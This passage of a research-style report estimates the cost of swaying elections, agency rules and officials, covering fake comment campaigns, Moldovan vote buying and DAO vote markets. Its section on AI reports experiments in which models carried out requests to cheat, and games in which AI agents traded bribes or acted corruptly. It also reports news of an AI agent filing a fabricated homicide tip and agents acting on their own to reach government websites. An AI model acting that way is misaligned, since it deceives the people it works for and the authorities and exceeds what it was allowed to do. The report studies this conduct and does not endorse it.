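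The Bay Area's rules would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes, according to Green. The board voted in November 2026 to go ahead, although regulators had recommended a delay (Sierra Club, *Bay Area Air District moves forward with nation’s strongest water heater standards*, 2026). The rules take effect in 2028 (Canary Media, *Bay Area finalizes rules to boost heat-pump water heater adoption*). The opponents may have delayed the rules, but they did not block them.

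Washington State has an even simpler form of comment, in which people sign in online for or against a bill before a hearing. It became the subject of a dispute in early 2026, when a proposed income tax on high earners drew a record number of sign-ins, mostly against. The chair of the House committee considering the tax said that potentially tens of thousands of them were fraudulent or duplicates (Washington House Democrats, 2026). *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the names included dozens of leaders of unions that supported the tax, and a state senator who appeared twice.

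Wilson said this was apparently the first such campaign driven by an AI-backed system. Republican senators rejected the claim that the sign-ins came from bots and thanked people for answering their call to oppose the tax, according to Washington Senate Republicans' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill*. Signing in doesn't require writing a letter, so a language model would add little to an ordinary computer script. The committee recommended the bill anyway, with nine members in favour and five against, according to Washington State Legislature's *HOUSE BILL REPORT*.

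KUOW, a public radio station in Seattle, notes that sign-ins are a better measure of how well interest groups can organise than of public opinion. The previous record was more than 45,000 sign-ins, almost all against a property tax bill that failed in committee in 2025. Bills have both passed and failed after large numbers of sign-ins, and neither case shows what legislators would have done with fewer.

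Officials in North Carolina, the Bay Area and Washington State all decided against the side that sent the mass messages, which suggests volume alone is often not enough to win. But these cases are public because somebody became suspicious. A more careful campaign, with varied letters and plausible senders, might have succeeded without being reported.

### AI-assisted letters from real residents

Newport City Council in Wales is hearing from real residents who use AI to help them write. The council has received a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing", according to *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026). Staff have more to read, and the important issues may be harder to find.

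AI saves time for the person writing a letter but not necessarily for the person answering it. Handling 1,000 extra letters at 15 minutes each would take one council employee 250 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The council could use AI to sort and summarise the letters, but someone would still have to check the facts in a complaint before acting on it.

Such letters can also improve the information officials get. A resident who writes poorly, or who doesn't know which planning rule applies, can now make a case that used to require a confident writer or a lawyer. But a letter that took a minute to write is weaker evidence of strong feeling than one that took an evening. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets someone register an objection to housing projects and automatically submits it against every project under review. A council can learn from such an objection that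 a resident dislikes new housing, but hardly anything about the site.

Plummer worries that as AI comments multiply, officials will find all comments less credible. Residents who write their own letters would then lose influence, as would campaigns that send fake ones. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators may come to rely more on polls and town meetings. Speaking at a meeting is harder to automate, but Martin and Venugopal found that speakers at California council meetings were older and more likely to own homes than other registered voters.

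California has tried to distinguish AI from the people who use it. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), a law signed in September 2026 started as Cabaldon's proposal to let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. The bill clarified that an AI system is not a "person" in public comment. While it was before the California State Assembly, a committee analysis recommended amendments to protect people's right to use AI when they take part. Such amendments would protect residents who write the way Newport's do. The definition of a person doesn't directly address a letter that a human wrote and signed with someone else's name, as may have happened to the three people in Los Angeles.

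## Evidence on automating bribery

To bribe someone, an outsider has to find a willing person, make an offer, check that the person delivered, pay, and keep everyone quiet. Software has done parts of this work on a large scale, mostly to buy citizens' votes. The best-documented case is from Moldova in October 2024, when the country held a presidential election and a referendum on adding the goal of joining the European Union to its constitution.

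### The Moldovan network

Moldovan police say that associates of Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman living in Russia, ran a network that paid people to vote against EU membership and for pro-Russian candidates. About $39 million went into accounts that about 138,000 Moldovans held at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under Western sanctions, according to DW's *Moldovan police explain how Russia meddled in recent polls* (2024). Shor denies wrongdoing (Dysa, *Moldova police say businessman Shor channelled $24 million to pay off voters*, 2024).

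The average is $283 per account, but police put the price of a vote at about €100 ($108). They also counted 1.4 million transactions, about ten per account, and some of the money paid for other work. Two reporters from the newspaper Ziarul de Gardă, Măriuța Nistor and Natalia Zaharescu, joined the network under false names and described it in an investigation published by the European Press Prize. Nistor received two payments of 15,000 roubles, about $300 in total, as wages for activist work such as handing out leaflets.

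The network used chatbots on the messaging app Telegram to register people and collect photos of their identity cards. The bots also told people how to open a bank account and which tasks they could do for money, according to the non-profit group Alliance4Europe. Police closed 97 bots in October, as reported by Kulakova, in *Russia Transferred $40 Million to Moldova for Voter Bribery, Police Report Claims*. (IPN's *97 Telegram groups suspended for involvement in voter corruption* describes the same police briefing but calls them groups.)

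These bots used simple automation, not advanced AI. Programs could collect documents and send instructions long before ChatGPT, and none of the reports on these bots mentions a language model. DFRLab's *Telegram network seeks to manipulate Moldova’s local political discourse* (2025) describes signs of AI use in a separate set of 39 Telegram channels, but those channels spread political messages and didn't pay anyone.

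The software mainly saved the network from carrying cash. One manager told recruits to register with the chatbot because he didn't want to fly to Moscow twenty times at €1,000 a trip. Travellers could bring in just under $10,000 without declaring it (Ernst, 2024, *Russia allegedly spent $39mn to buy votes in Moldova*), so carrying $39 million undeclared would have taken at least 3,900 trips.

People still did most of the other work. Activists recruited neighbours and friends for bonuses. On election day, Zaharescu's coordinator demanded to know how many of her recruits had voted. Other coordinators got around ballot secrecy, which normally hinders vote buyers, by checking photos that people had taken of their ballots.

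Middlemen also kept taking a share. Nistor's first payment was worth about 2,700 lei. Fees and a poor exchange rate reduced this to 2,300, and the village coordinator, Raisa, then kept 1,000. Nistor got 1,300 lei, less than half of what the network had sent.

The network was bad at keeping secrets. Nistor registered with a forged identity card, and the bank opened an account for a woman who didn't exist. A human check also failed when Raisa asked Nistor whether she was a spy or with the police, and believed her when she said no.

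### A narrow defeat

The side that paid for votes lost. The referendum passed with 50.35% in favour, a margin of about 10,600 votes out of nearly 1.5 million, after ballots from Moldovans abroad overturned an early lead for "no". President Maia Sandu, whom the network opposed, then won the presidential run-off in November.

If about 5,300 people had switched from "yes" to "no", the referendum would have gone the other way. That number is less than 4% of the number of account holders. Opinion polls had predicted a much better result for "yes", as one would expect if the payments changed many votes, but polls can be wrong for other reasons.

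Nobody knows how many votes the money changed. If one account holder in five voted "no" only because of the payments, the network gained about 27,600 votes at roughly $1,400 each. Each vote gained would have cost less if account holders also persuaded relatives to vote "no". DW reported an estimate that two to four other people were involved for every account holder, which would mean 414,000 to 690,000 people in all. But only about 739,000 people voted "no", so unless the estimate is far too high, the network must have paid many people who already agreed with it.

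### The 2025 election and the courts

The payments continued before the September 2025 parliamentary election. The same bank app was still in use, but money now reached voters through cryptocurrency and a second app, according to Radio Moldova's *Russia's 'vote-buying' attempts in Moldova evolve with new app*. Police carried out about 200 raids that month and detained 24 people. Investigators in one operation said a Telegram bot had helped turn the transfers into cash, according to Moldpres' *Moldovan law-enforcers make 46 searches in voters' corruption case; one person detained*. The electoral commission barred Shor's political bloc from running, and the governing pro-European party kept its majority.

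The police chief warned that anyone who sold a vote for 1,000 lei risked a fine of 37,500 lei. A person who cared only about money would refuse the offer if the chance of a fine was above 2.7%. By late October 2024, police had documented about 520 people involved in the scheme, or 0.4% of the number of accounts. If the chance of a fine had stayed at that level, the average penalty per seller would have been about 140 lei, far less than the payment. The risk may have risen since, because the police kept investigating.

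A few cases have reached a verdict. In July 2026, a court gave suspended prison sentences to "Aunt Raia" and two other people from the reporters' investigation, and prosecutors said they would appeal (Sereteanu, *«Тетя Рая» и еще двое фигурантов дела об электоральной коррупции*, 2026). On 1 December 2026, another court sentenced a regional head of Shor's banned party to four years, two of them suspended, for helping the party accept illegal money in 2022 (Tribuna, *Președinta organizației teritoriale Telenești a fostului Partid Politic „Șor”, recunoscută vinovată*, 2026). Her conviction came four years after the offence, which was unrelated to the referendum.

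Courts have had trouble enforcing penalties against Shor's wider circle. Calmis reports in *Șor și cei 40 de complici* that at least 17 of the 40 accomplices tried in Moldova fled before they were convicted. Calmis also reports, in *Câți bani (nu) a recuperat Republica Moldova de la condamnații*, that the state has recovered only about 5% of the money that courts ordered 23 convicted members to repay.

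### Buying votes in online organisations

Software can automate much more of vote buying when votes are public and buying them is not clearly illegal. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an online group whose members vote on things like how to spend shared money. Members usually get votes in proportion to their holdings of the group's digital tokens, and anyone can look up how an account voted. A smart contract can therefore check the vote and pay the voter, so the buyer and the voter don't have to trust each other.

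A large market for such votes already exists. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, value vote buying in one system, Curve, at more than $250 million. They also report that LobbyFi, a service that sells votes, controls 8–14% of the votes on major proposals in the DAO Arbitrum. *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.99 between an option's share of the bribes and its share of the votes in one large group of Curve voters. This doesn't prove that the bribes caused the votes, since buyers may spend most on options that are already popular.

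Votes can be very cheap to rent. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that in April 2025, someone paid about $10,000 through LobbyFi for the votes attached to $6.5 million of Arbitrum tokens. That was about 0.15% of the tokens' price. The votes went to a candidate for a committee seat that paid nearly $100,000 over a year.

Token owners who rent out their votes still have a reason to care what happens to the organisation, because a bad decision could lower the value of their tokens. Many owners hand their votes to delegates, who may own few tokens themselves. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, suggests that having less at stake could make delegates much cheaper to bribe.

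A later purchase shows why the rental price can be misleading. The security firm blockful spent 1.4 ether, about $5,000, on votes for itself in an election to Arbitrum's Security Council, which can make emergency changes to the system. It announced the purchase, said it wanted to expose a weakness, and promised to resign if it won. Other delegates then used votes they had been holding back, and blockful lost. blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security* estimates that a guaranteed seat would cost about $8.5 million in tokens, some 1,700 times what the firm had spent. Blockful might have won for much less than that if it hadn't announced the purchase.

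Vote buying in a DAO can also be secret. In *DAO Decentralization*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) built a working prototype that paid people only if they voted as directed and hid who had taken part. They considered it a future threat, because most DAOs had a few members with so many votes that a briber could deal with them directly. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) likewise argues that a briber has to bribe the holders of more tokens as ownership spreads.

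Breckenridge and colleagues calculated how much the price of a bribe depends on whether the briber can verify how people voted. Even if a DAO hid individual ballots, exact totals could reveal some of them. If Alice has 1.2 votes and everyone else has 1, she voted for the side whose total ends in .2. They proposed adding small random errors to the published totals while still announcing the correct winner. When at least five voters would have had to switch to change the result, this multiplied the minimum bribe by 4.1 on average. These results come from applying a model with rational voters to records of real votes, so they don't show what bribers would actually pay.

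The table compares who did each task in Moldova and in DAOs.

| Task | Moldova, 2024 | DAOs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sellers | Activists recruited people they knew | Owners offer their votes through a service |
| Making the offer | Activists and managers, with instructions from bots | Software posts a price |
| Checking the vote | Coordinators counted voters and looked at ballot photos | Software reads the public record |
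| Paying | A bank app, as well as cash | Software pays automatically |
| Keeping quiet | People, who let in two reporters | Often unnecessary, though a prototype can hide sellers |

City council members also vote in public, but a smart contract would help a briber less than that might suggest, because anyone can already see how a member voted. The harder tasks are finding a member willing to break the law and making an offer the member won't report. A smart contract could make the promise to pay believable, which matters for the contingent offers in some economic models.

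### Delegating dishonesty to AI

Language models could take over offering bribes from people, if they comply with dishonest requests. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do in 13 experiments, though none involved bribery. In the first two, people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to report them.

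| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By giving a program exact rules | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train a program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could ask for profit without explicitly stating the lie. The 15% figure depends partly on how the researchers defined honesty, because they counted moving the dial even one notch away from "maximize accuracy" as partial cheating. But the main findings held when they analyzed the size of the reported numbers instead.

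The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language for a human or an AI model. In the die-roll task, people asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans. Human agents carried out only about 25–40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60% of such requests in a tax-evasion task and about 95% in the die-roll task.

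A general reminder about honesty barely changed the behaviour of three of the four models. Explicitly banning misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best. A company that wanted to prevent bribery this way would have to anticipate the request and specifically ban it.

The experiments tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, and the stakes were a few cents. A request to bribe an official is much more obviously criminal than a request to falsely report a six on a die roll, so models may refuse it more often. The experiments are better evidence that vague instructions encourage cheating than of what a current model would do if asked to pay a bribe.

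### Bribes between AI agents

In newer experiments, AI models can both offer and receive bribes. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which five agents could contribute points to a shared pool. One agent, the leader, could fine the others, and in some games the others could privately offer the leader points.

When GPT-5.6 Luna played all the roles and leaders were told only to maximise their own earnings, members who contributed nothing were fined an average of 7.7 points if they made no offer and 1.8 if they did. Leaders told to put the group's earnings first imposed smaller fines, but still treated members who made offers more leniently, fining them 0.7 points instead of 2.3. When Claude Haiku 5.5 played the roles, members rarely made offers, and leaders often imposed heavier fines on those who did.

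Publishing the offers and fines didn't reliably help. Some games included an agent that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point per round. With GPT-5.6 Luna, adding this agent reduced the group's earnings by 15–19% when offers and fines were private and by 20–26% when they were public. Members may have learned from the public records that paying the leader worked.

An institution's structure may affect whether AI agents act corruptly as much as the choice of model does. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026), AI agents played government bodies such as a treasury and a parliament, and another model checked the runs for corruption. When the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, core corruption, such as abuse of authority, appeared in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on how power and oversight were arranged. One small Qwen model acted corruptly in every run under all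 three arrangements.

Neither experiment shows that an AI agent would bribe a person. In the bribery games, the rules allowed private payments and the points had no value outside the game. In the government simulation, the agents faced no real penalty.

### Records, refusals and reports

Automation can also make a briber easier to catch. The Moldovan police chief said that every electronic transaction leaves a trace, and Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. The police could count accounts and transfers in the bank scheme, but they learned about one district's cash payments only after a search, when someone with a minor role agreed to cooperate. The coordinator there had paid 36 people and prepared money for more than 300 others.

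But these records have led to few known punishments. The Russian state owns the bank, refuses to extradite Shor and is unlikely to help Moldovan prosecutors. The three sentences handed down in July 2026 followed an investigation by reporters with hidden cameras. Electronic records probably deter bribery more when the briber, the bank and the court are all in the same country.

A human go-between can refuse to pass on a bribe or report it to the police, and an AI model might do the same. The evidence on refusal is mixed, since older models obeyed most requests to cheat while Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered bribes. A briber could also choose a model modified so that it doesn't refuse. There is even less evidence on reporting. In October 2026, news outlets reported that an Anthropic agent had sent Philadelphia police a homicide tip, but the tip was fabricated, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI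 agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026). Police who received many false tips might start to ignore genuine ones.

### No known bribe of an official by an AI agent

As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of an AI agent bribing a public official. The closest recent incidents involved no payment or offer of money. Anthropic's agents, acting on their own, tried to gain access to government websites and filled out visa applications, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026).

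In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) studied a possible route to such a crime by giving AI agents simulated businesses to run. Many of the businesses went bankrupt. Pressure to recover the losses could change which tools the agents chose, and the alternatives were often harmful, including activities on the dark web. An agent told only to make money might therefore turn to crime without being asked to, much as people using the profit dial could cheat without asking for a lie, though this evidence comes from a simulation.

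The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened, because bribes come to light only when someone talks or investigators find them. There may also be no known case because AI would save a briber little. Montesinos typically paid Peruvian congressmen $5,000 to $20,000 a month, so his costs would hardly have fallen if software had negotiated the bribes for free. Software could contact hundreds of officials instead of two, but each extra offer is another chance to be reported to the police. Automation saves the most when a buyer has to make thousands of small payments, as in Moldova, but even there it did not replace the people who recruited voters and checked on them.

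## Comparing the prices of different decisions

An outsider usually has to win over far fewer people on a board than in an election, but may have to pay each of them far more. The table compares order-of-magnitude prices for eight kinds of decision. The election prices come mostly from advertising costs, and the others from records of bribes, foreign aid and comment campaigns.

| Kind of decision | Who decides | How many must change | Price without AI | What AI makes cheaper | What still limits the buyer |
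|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National election (US president, 2024) | 155.2 million voters | About 115,000, in three states | At least $40 million with perfect foresight, billions in practice | Writing and conversation | Reaching voters; rival spending |
| Legislative seat (close US House race) | About 350,000 voters | A few thousand | Millions to tens of millions of dollars | Writing and conversation | Reaching voters; rival spending |
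| Local ballot measure | Thousands of voters | Hundreds to thousands | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Writing and conversation | Firm opinions about local projects |
| Off-cycle school or special-district seat | Hundreds to thousands of voters | Dozens to hundreds | Thousands of dollars on paper; almost nothing if nobody else runs | Writing | Few people willing to talk; one seat is rarely a majority |
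| Council zoning vote | A handful of members | One to three | Unknown | Drafting; finding votes that nobody is watching | Prison for bribery; angry residents |
| Agency rule open to comment | One official or a board | Two of 12 on the Los Angeles air board | Unknown; 20,000 comments might cost $10,000 | Writing varied comments | Officials who discount volume; courts |
| Vote in an international body | From 15 governments to nearly 200 | Sometimes one | Possibly millions of dollars in aid per government | Very little | Few buyers have an aid budget |
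| Ruling by a single official | One person | One | Unknown; Peruvian judges took $5,000–$10,000 a month | Drafting arguments | Prison for bribery; appeals |

For the presidency, $40 million is roughly the cost of 115,000 votes at $365 each, the estimate for television ads. For the House race, suppose 350,000 people vote and the margin is two percentage points, so about 3,500 people would have to switch. At $200 each, the estimate for Senate ads, persuading them would cost $700,000. The table gives a higher figure because the other side also advertises. AdImpact's *In Review ’24* reports that 13 of the 17 House seats that changed party in 2024 drew more than $10 million each in ad spending.

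Council votes, agency rules and official rulings take the fewest people to change, but nobody has measured what it costs to change them legally. Court records and Peru's archives show what bribes a few officials took, but these are weak evidence of the price of an ordinary decision.

### Margins and spending by office

Most seats are won by much wider margins than the seat in that House race. The next table gives average margins from Ballotpedia's *School board incumbent margin of victory analysis, 2024*. For Congress, the spending column shows the candidates' total spending divided by the number of seats, based on the Federal Election Commission's *Statistical Summary of 24-Month Campaign Activity of the 2023-2024 Election Cycle* (2025). It leaves out spending by other groups. State figures come from the John Locke Foundation's *How Campaign Money Moved in North Carolina 2024 Legislative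 Elections*, and council figures from the Massachusetts Office of Campaign and Political Finance's *Council candidates from large cities spend $5.5 million in 2025 election* (2025). School board figures are members' own reports of what their last campaign cost, from Valant, Perera and Zerbino's *Main findings from a survey of America's school board members* (2026).

| Office | Votes cast per seat | Average winning margin, 2024 | Candidates' spending |
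|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate | About 3 million | 16.9% | About $44 million per seat |
| US House | About 350,000 | 27.3% | About $5 million per seat |
| State legislature | Tens of thousands | 27.3% | About $455,000 per seat in North Carolina |
| City council | Varies widely | Unknown | Average of $2,546 to $59,257 per candidate, depending on the city |
| School board | Often a few thousand | 14.7% | Under $100 for most members in small districts, over $5,000 for most in large ones |

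School board elections look closer than the others partly because of how Ballotpedia counted them. The school board average covers only races in which an incumbent faced an opponent, while the House average covers all 435 seats. Many boards also fill several seats at once, which spreads the votes over more candidates and makes the gaps between them smaller. Still, four votes decided one Texas race in 2024, and a candidate in Maine won by a single vote after a recount, according to Ballotpedia's *School board elections, 2025*.

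At the other extreme, Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz found that nearly half of school board races go uncontested and that incumbents who run again win more than 80% of the time. Still, about 53% of incumbents leave in a typical election cycle. Kogan told Education Week (2025) that boards change mainly because members decide not to run again. An interest group with a willing local candidate might therefore gain a seat with little more effort than filing the papers. This is legal, and ordinary residents join school boards the same way.

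The smallest places have the least data. *American Local Government Elections Database* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the most complete public collection of local results, covers about 57,000 contests, all in medium and large cities and counties. Special districts, where turnout can fall below 5%, may have the cheapest elections to sway, but there is hardly any systematic evidence about them.

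Spending is a poor guide to the price of a seat, because candidates spend most where the race is close. Minkin's *The 118th Congress Fundraising Treadmill* reports that House members in toss-up races raised about $10,900 a day, or about $8 million over a two-year term. Spending more also doesn't guarantee a win. One candidate for Boston's city council lost despite spending $284,591 in 2025, the second-highest total of any candidate.

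A vote may also cost more in a small election than in a large one. Cagé and Bekkouche (2018), in *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote*, studied about 45,000 candidates in French elections between 1993 and 2014. Popular candidates attract donations, so simply comparing spending with votes would exaggerate the effect of money. To avoid this, they used changes in party finance rules, such as a 1995 ban on company donations, which hurt some candidates more than others. They estimated that the main parties paid about €6 to €16 per vote in elections to the national parliament and €25 to €29 in municipal elections.

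American television ads show the opposite pattern, with votes for governor costing less than votes for president. Campaign money may work best on people who know little about the candidates, which could explain both findings. Cagé and Bekkouche suggest that French voters are better informed about local candidates, whereas few Americans can say anything about their state treasurer. The French figures also come from a system that caps spending and bans paid political ads on television and radio. Voters may know a school board candidate well or hardly at all, depending on the town. Small elections are cheap because they take few votes to win, not necessarily because each vote is cheap.

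### An election with 1,000 voters

Suppose 10% of a district's 10,000 eligible voters vote, and the leading candidate wins 540 to 460. If 41 of the winner's voters switched, the other candidate would win 501 to 499. Chen and colleagues estimate that YouTube ads cost $100 per switched vote, so 41 switches would cost $4,100. At their price for chatbot conversations, $48 to $74 per switched vote, the total would be about $2,000 to $3,000.

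No one could actually buy the election at the chatbot price, because the district would run out of people to talk to. If one conversation in 20 changes a vote, 41 switches take 820 conversations with people who will vote, and there are only 1,000 such people. When Chen and colleagues offered people $1 to chat, only 73 of the 8,253 who saw the ad made at least two statements. At that rate, showing the ad to everyone in the district would have this result:

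```
conversations:            10,000 × (73 ÷ 8,253) = 88
people persuaded:         88 × 5%               = 4.4
of whom actually vote:    4.4 × 10%             = 0.44
```

The campaign would spend about $320 and could expect to change less than one vote. Showing the ad only to the 1,000 people who will vote would cost a tenth as much but would not change more votes.

To get 41 votes, the outsider would need both a far more persuasive chatbot and an unusually good response. Even if all 88 conversations changed the person's mind, only about nine of those people would vote. People who answer a political ad are probably more likely to vote than their neighbours, but even if all 88 voted, a five-point effect would yield only four or five votes.

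The YouTube price has a similar problem. It assumes that one view in 2,000 wins a vote, so 41 votes take 82,000 views, or 82 for each of the 1,000 voters. People would surely stop paying attention long before that. If 14% of the ads' survey effect survives, as the median expert guessed, six views per voter would be enough and the election would cost about $290. The ads could be cheap or nearly useless depending on how much each view changes votes, which nobody has measured in an election this small.

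Mail can reach almost everyone, but at a higher price. Summit Daily's *Summit school board candidates raise over $30K in campaign funds* reports that a group of four school board candidates in a Colorado county spent just under $8,000 to send mail to about 7,000 residents. At that rate, about $1.14 per resident, reaching the 1,000 voters in the example would cost over $1,100. The mail may not win their votes, since campaign contact in general elections had an average effect of about zero.

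People who vote in elections with 10% turnout may be especially hard to persuade. Berry cites research that found teachers were about seven times as likely as other people to vote in school district elections, and teachers are unlikely to base their votes for school board on an ad.

The outsider could instead look for 81 extra supporters among the 9,000 people who don't vote, fewer than one in 100 of them. A union or a church might already have that many members in the district. An outsider without local ties would have to find these supporters and then pay to reach them.

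### Debating a town for $50

One published estimate is far lower. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) estimate in *Tailored Truths* that an AI could debate everyone in a town of fewer than 50,000 people for about $50, "assuming they're all approachable online". They note that 96% of American towns are that small.

That works out at a tenth of a cent per person, the cost of one debate in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, used made-up statistics. The most persuasive version used three AI agents together to tailor false statistics to the person's background and personality. It cost 0.449 cents per debate, or about $225 for the town.

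The experiment had 33 participants, recruited online, who discussed subjects such as space tourism and lab-grown meat. After debating the three-agent version, 51% moved toward the AI's side, compared with 32% after reading a passage written by a person. With so few participants, each figure has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Timm and colleagues were right to tell participants immediately afterwards that the statistics were probably false, but this meant they couldn't test whether the effect lasted.

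The $50 leaves out the residents' time. A debate took about 15 minutes, so debating 50,000 people would take 12,500 hours of their attention. Chen and colleagues' ads give an idea of how much of that attention a campaign could get:

| | Timm and colleagues' assumption | At the uptake Chen and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the invitation | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Conversations | 50,000 | About 440 |
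| Cost | $50 | About $1,600 |
| People persuaded, at 5% | 2,500 | About 22 |
| Votes changed, at 15% turnout | 375 | About 3 |

The turnout is Timm and colleagues' figure for local council elections. If the campaign could somehow get everyone to talk at the $3.68 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid when they offered no reward, the conversations would cost $184,000. The $50 is a reasonable estimate of the computing cost, which is the smallest part of the total.

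Timm and colleagues admit that changing people's minds is hard, and suggest that getting likely supporters to vote would be far easier. Their suggestion is more plausible, since only a few hundred people would have to turn out in a town of that size, but a reminder to vote also has to reach someone who will read it.

### Changing the assumptions

Reaching voters would cost much less if they already talked to a chatbot every day and its owner wanted to influence them. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, stealth arguments would have moved a vote on basic income by about one percentage point. At that rate, if all 1,000 voters in the example used the same chatbot, about ten would switch, well short of 41. Open argument works far better, but few people discuss their school board with a chatbot.

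The result changes if voters ask the chatbot whom to choose. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 voters did so, and 41 of them dropped the leader on its advice. The leader would lose without anyone paying for an ad. This is possible in a race between two unfamiliar candidates, although requests for voting advice are rare so far. The power would belong to the chatbot's owner or someone able to influence its sources, not to a typical outsider.

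Rival campaigns can use the same AI tools. In New York's 19th congressional district in 2024, supporters of the challenger spent $27 million on general election ads and supporters of the incumbent spent $19.3 million, so the effects of most of that money probably cancelled out. *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote* (Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte, 2020) found that when one party spent more in British and French parliamentary elections, other parties lost votes. It also found that when an incumbent spent more, more challengers ran, and they spent more themselves. If AI made writing free for both sides, they would still compete for the same voters' attention and could bid up the price of ads.

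Many small elections have no rival campaign, so a $4,100 campaign in a district where most winners spend under $100 could face no organised reply. But it would be dozens of times larger than residents were used to, and some would probably ask who was paying for it.

Once the public pays attention, the price rises in several ways. Texas Public Radio (2024) reports that candidates in contested races for one San Antonio school board raised $3,000 to $4,000 in 2016 and 2020, and that by 2024 they were raising far more. More people may also vote. If turnout in the example rose from 10% to 30% and the leader kept the same percentage lead, the margin would grow to 240 votes. The outsider would then need 121 switches, at a cost of $12,100 instead of $4,100. (The new voters could also prefer the other candidate, in which case the outsider would need fewer switches, or none.)

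A decision that is easy to reverse is worth less, even if its price stays the same. If there is an even chance that a later vote will undo it, an outsider pays on average twice as much for each decision that lasts. On a seven-member school board, one seat may not be enough to decide a vote. About 38% of members told Valant and colleagues that their board was divided into factions, at least to some extent, and where the split is four to three, a single seat could tip the majority. Otherwise, the outsider might need four seats, which would cost $16,400 if all four races were like the one in the example. That majority might not last long, since about half of incumbents leave in each cycle. A zoning approval lasts longer, because the council can hardly take the permission back once a developer has put up a building.

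### Which rankings hold

The ranking of elections by size is fairly secure. Reversing the 2024 presidential election would have taken about 2,800 times as many vote switches as the small election in the example, so the small election would cost more only if each of its votes cost over 2,800 times as much. In France, a municipal vote cost at most about five times as much as a parliamentary one. Even the widest range that Bekkouche and colleagues found between parties, years and countries, from €2 to €93 per vote, is only about a 47-fold difference. Neighbouring rows of the table could still swap places, since a school board race in a large city can cost more than a ballot measure in a small town.

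There is also good evidence that AI cuts a larger share of the cost of a comment campaign than of an election campaign. Sending a comment to an agency is nearly free once someone has written it, whereas an election campaign has to pay to reach each voter. Whether AI makes agency rules cheaper to change than elections still depends on how much weight officials give to large numbers of comments.

We can only guess whether a small election is cheaper to sway than a single official. Suppose an official would take a $10,000 bribe, and the briber values staying out of prison at $2 million. If the chance of conviction is 1%, the expected penalty is $20,000 and the full price is $30,000. If the chance is 10%, the full price is $210,000. Nobody knows the real chance, because successful bribes leave no record. And many officials would refuse any sum. Choosing between ads and chatbots also requires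 guessing how much of the effect each has in surveys would carry over outside them.

Foreign aid is hard to place on the same scale. A few million dollars would be a lot for a company to pay for one vote in an international body, but a government that was going to give the aid anyway may get the vote at no extra cost.

If an official decides on the merits, an outsider with a good case may win a favourable ruling for only the cost of preparing the argument, which used to mean hiring a lawyer or an expert. AI might cut most of that cost, for residents as well as companies, but how often officials decide this way is also unknown.

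## Evidence on defences and where they do most

A defence raises the price of swaying a decision if it increases the number of votes an outsider has to change, the cost of winning each one, the chance that a paid voter won't vote as agreed, or the expected penalty. AI has mostly cut the cost of writing and conversation, so defences that raise the other parts of the price should work about as well whether or not the buyer uses AI.

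### Moving local elections to the national date

Holding a local election on the same day as a national one increases the number of votes an outsider must switch to reverse the result. In the earlier example of a school district with 20,000 adults and a ten-point lead, that number rises from about 130 to about 330. The change can also save money. *Revitalizing Local Democracy* (Hartney, 2021), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that Concord, California, estimated it would cost $58,000 to hold a separate election and $25,000 to join the national ballot.

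Hartney supports moving local elections to even years but expects this to make them somewhat more partisan. He also found that candidates endorsed by a teachers' union won 76% of competitive school board races in California in odd years and 68% in even years. If election timing caused the whole difference, the move would weaken teachers' unions, the strongest local group, but their candidates would still win about two in three competitive races.

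A longer ballot could also make each vote cheaper to win, because it brings in people who know little about the board candidates, and television ads seem to move such people most. In the example, the outsider would spend less in total than before if the cost per vote fell by more than about 60%, but nobody knows how much it would fall, if at all. The date makes no difference where only one candidate runs, as in nearly half of school board races.

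The share of school districts that always hold their elections on the national election date rose from 47% in 2002 to 56% in 2018, according to Schueler and Houston (2026), in *Public Opinion on Electoral Policy*. California has since required nearly 1,000 districts to do so, but more than half of states still hold most school board elections off-cycle.

Schueler and Houston surveyed more than 8,600 people in 2023 to see whether public opinion is an obstacle. Some 55% wanted school board elections on the national date and 23% wanted a separate one. Among teachers, 72% preferred the national date, even though their unions have sometimes fought for separate elections. They also showed some randomly chosen people an argument before asking the question. Support for the national date rose by 8 percentage points among people who read that it increases turnout and by 9 points among those who read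 that it makes voters more representative. It fell by 11 points among those who read that it makes it harder for groups such as teachers' unions to influence results, but even in that group more people favoured the national date than a separate one.

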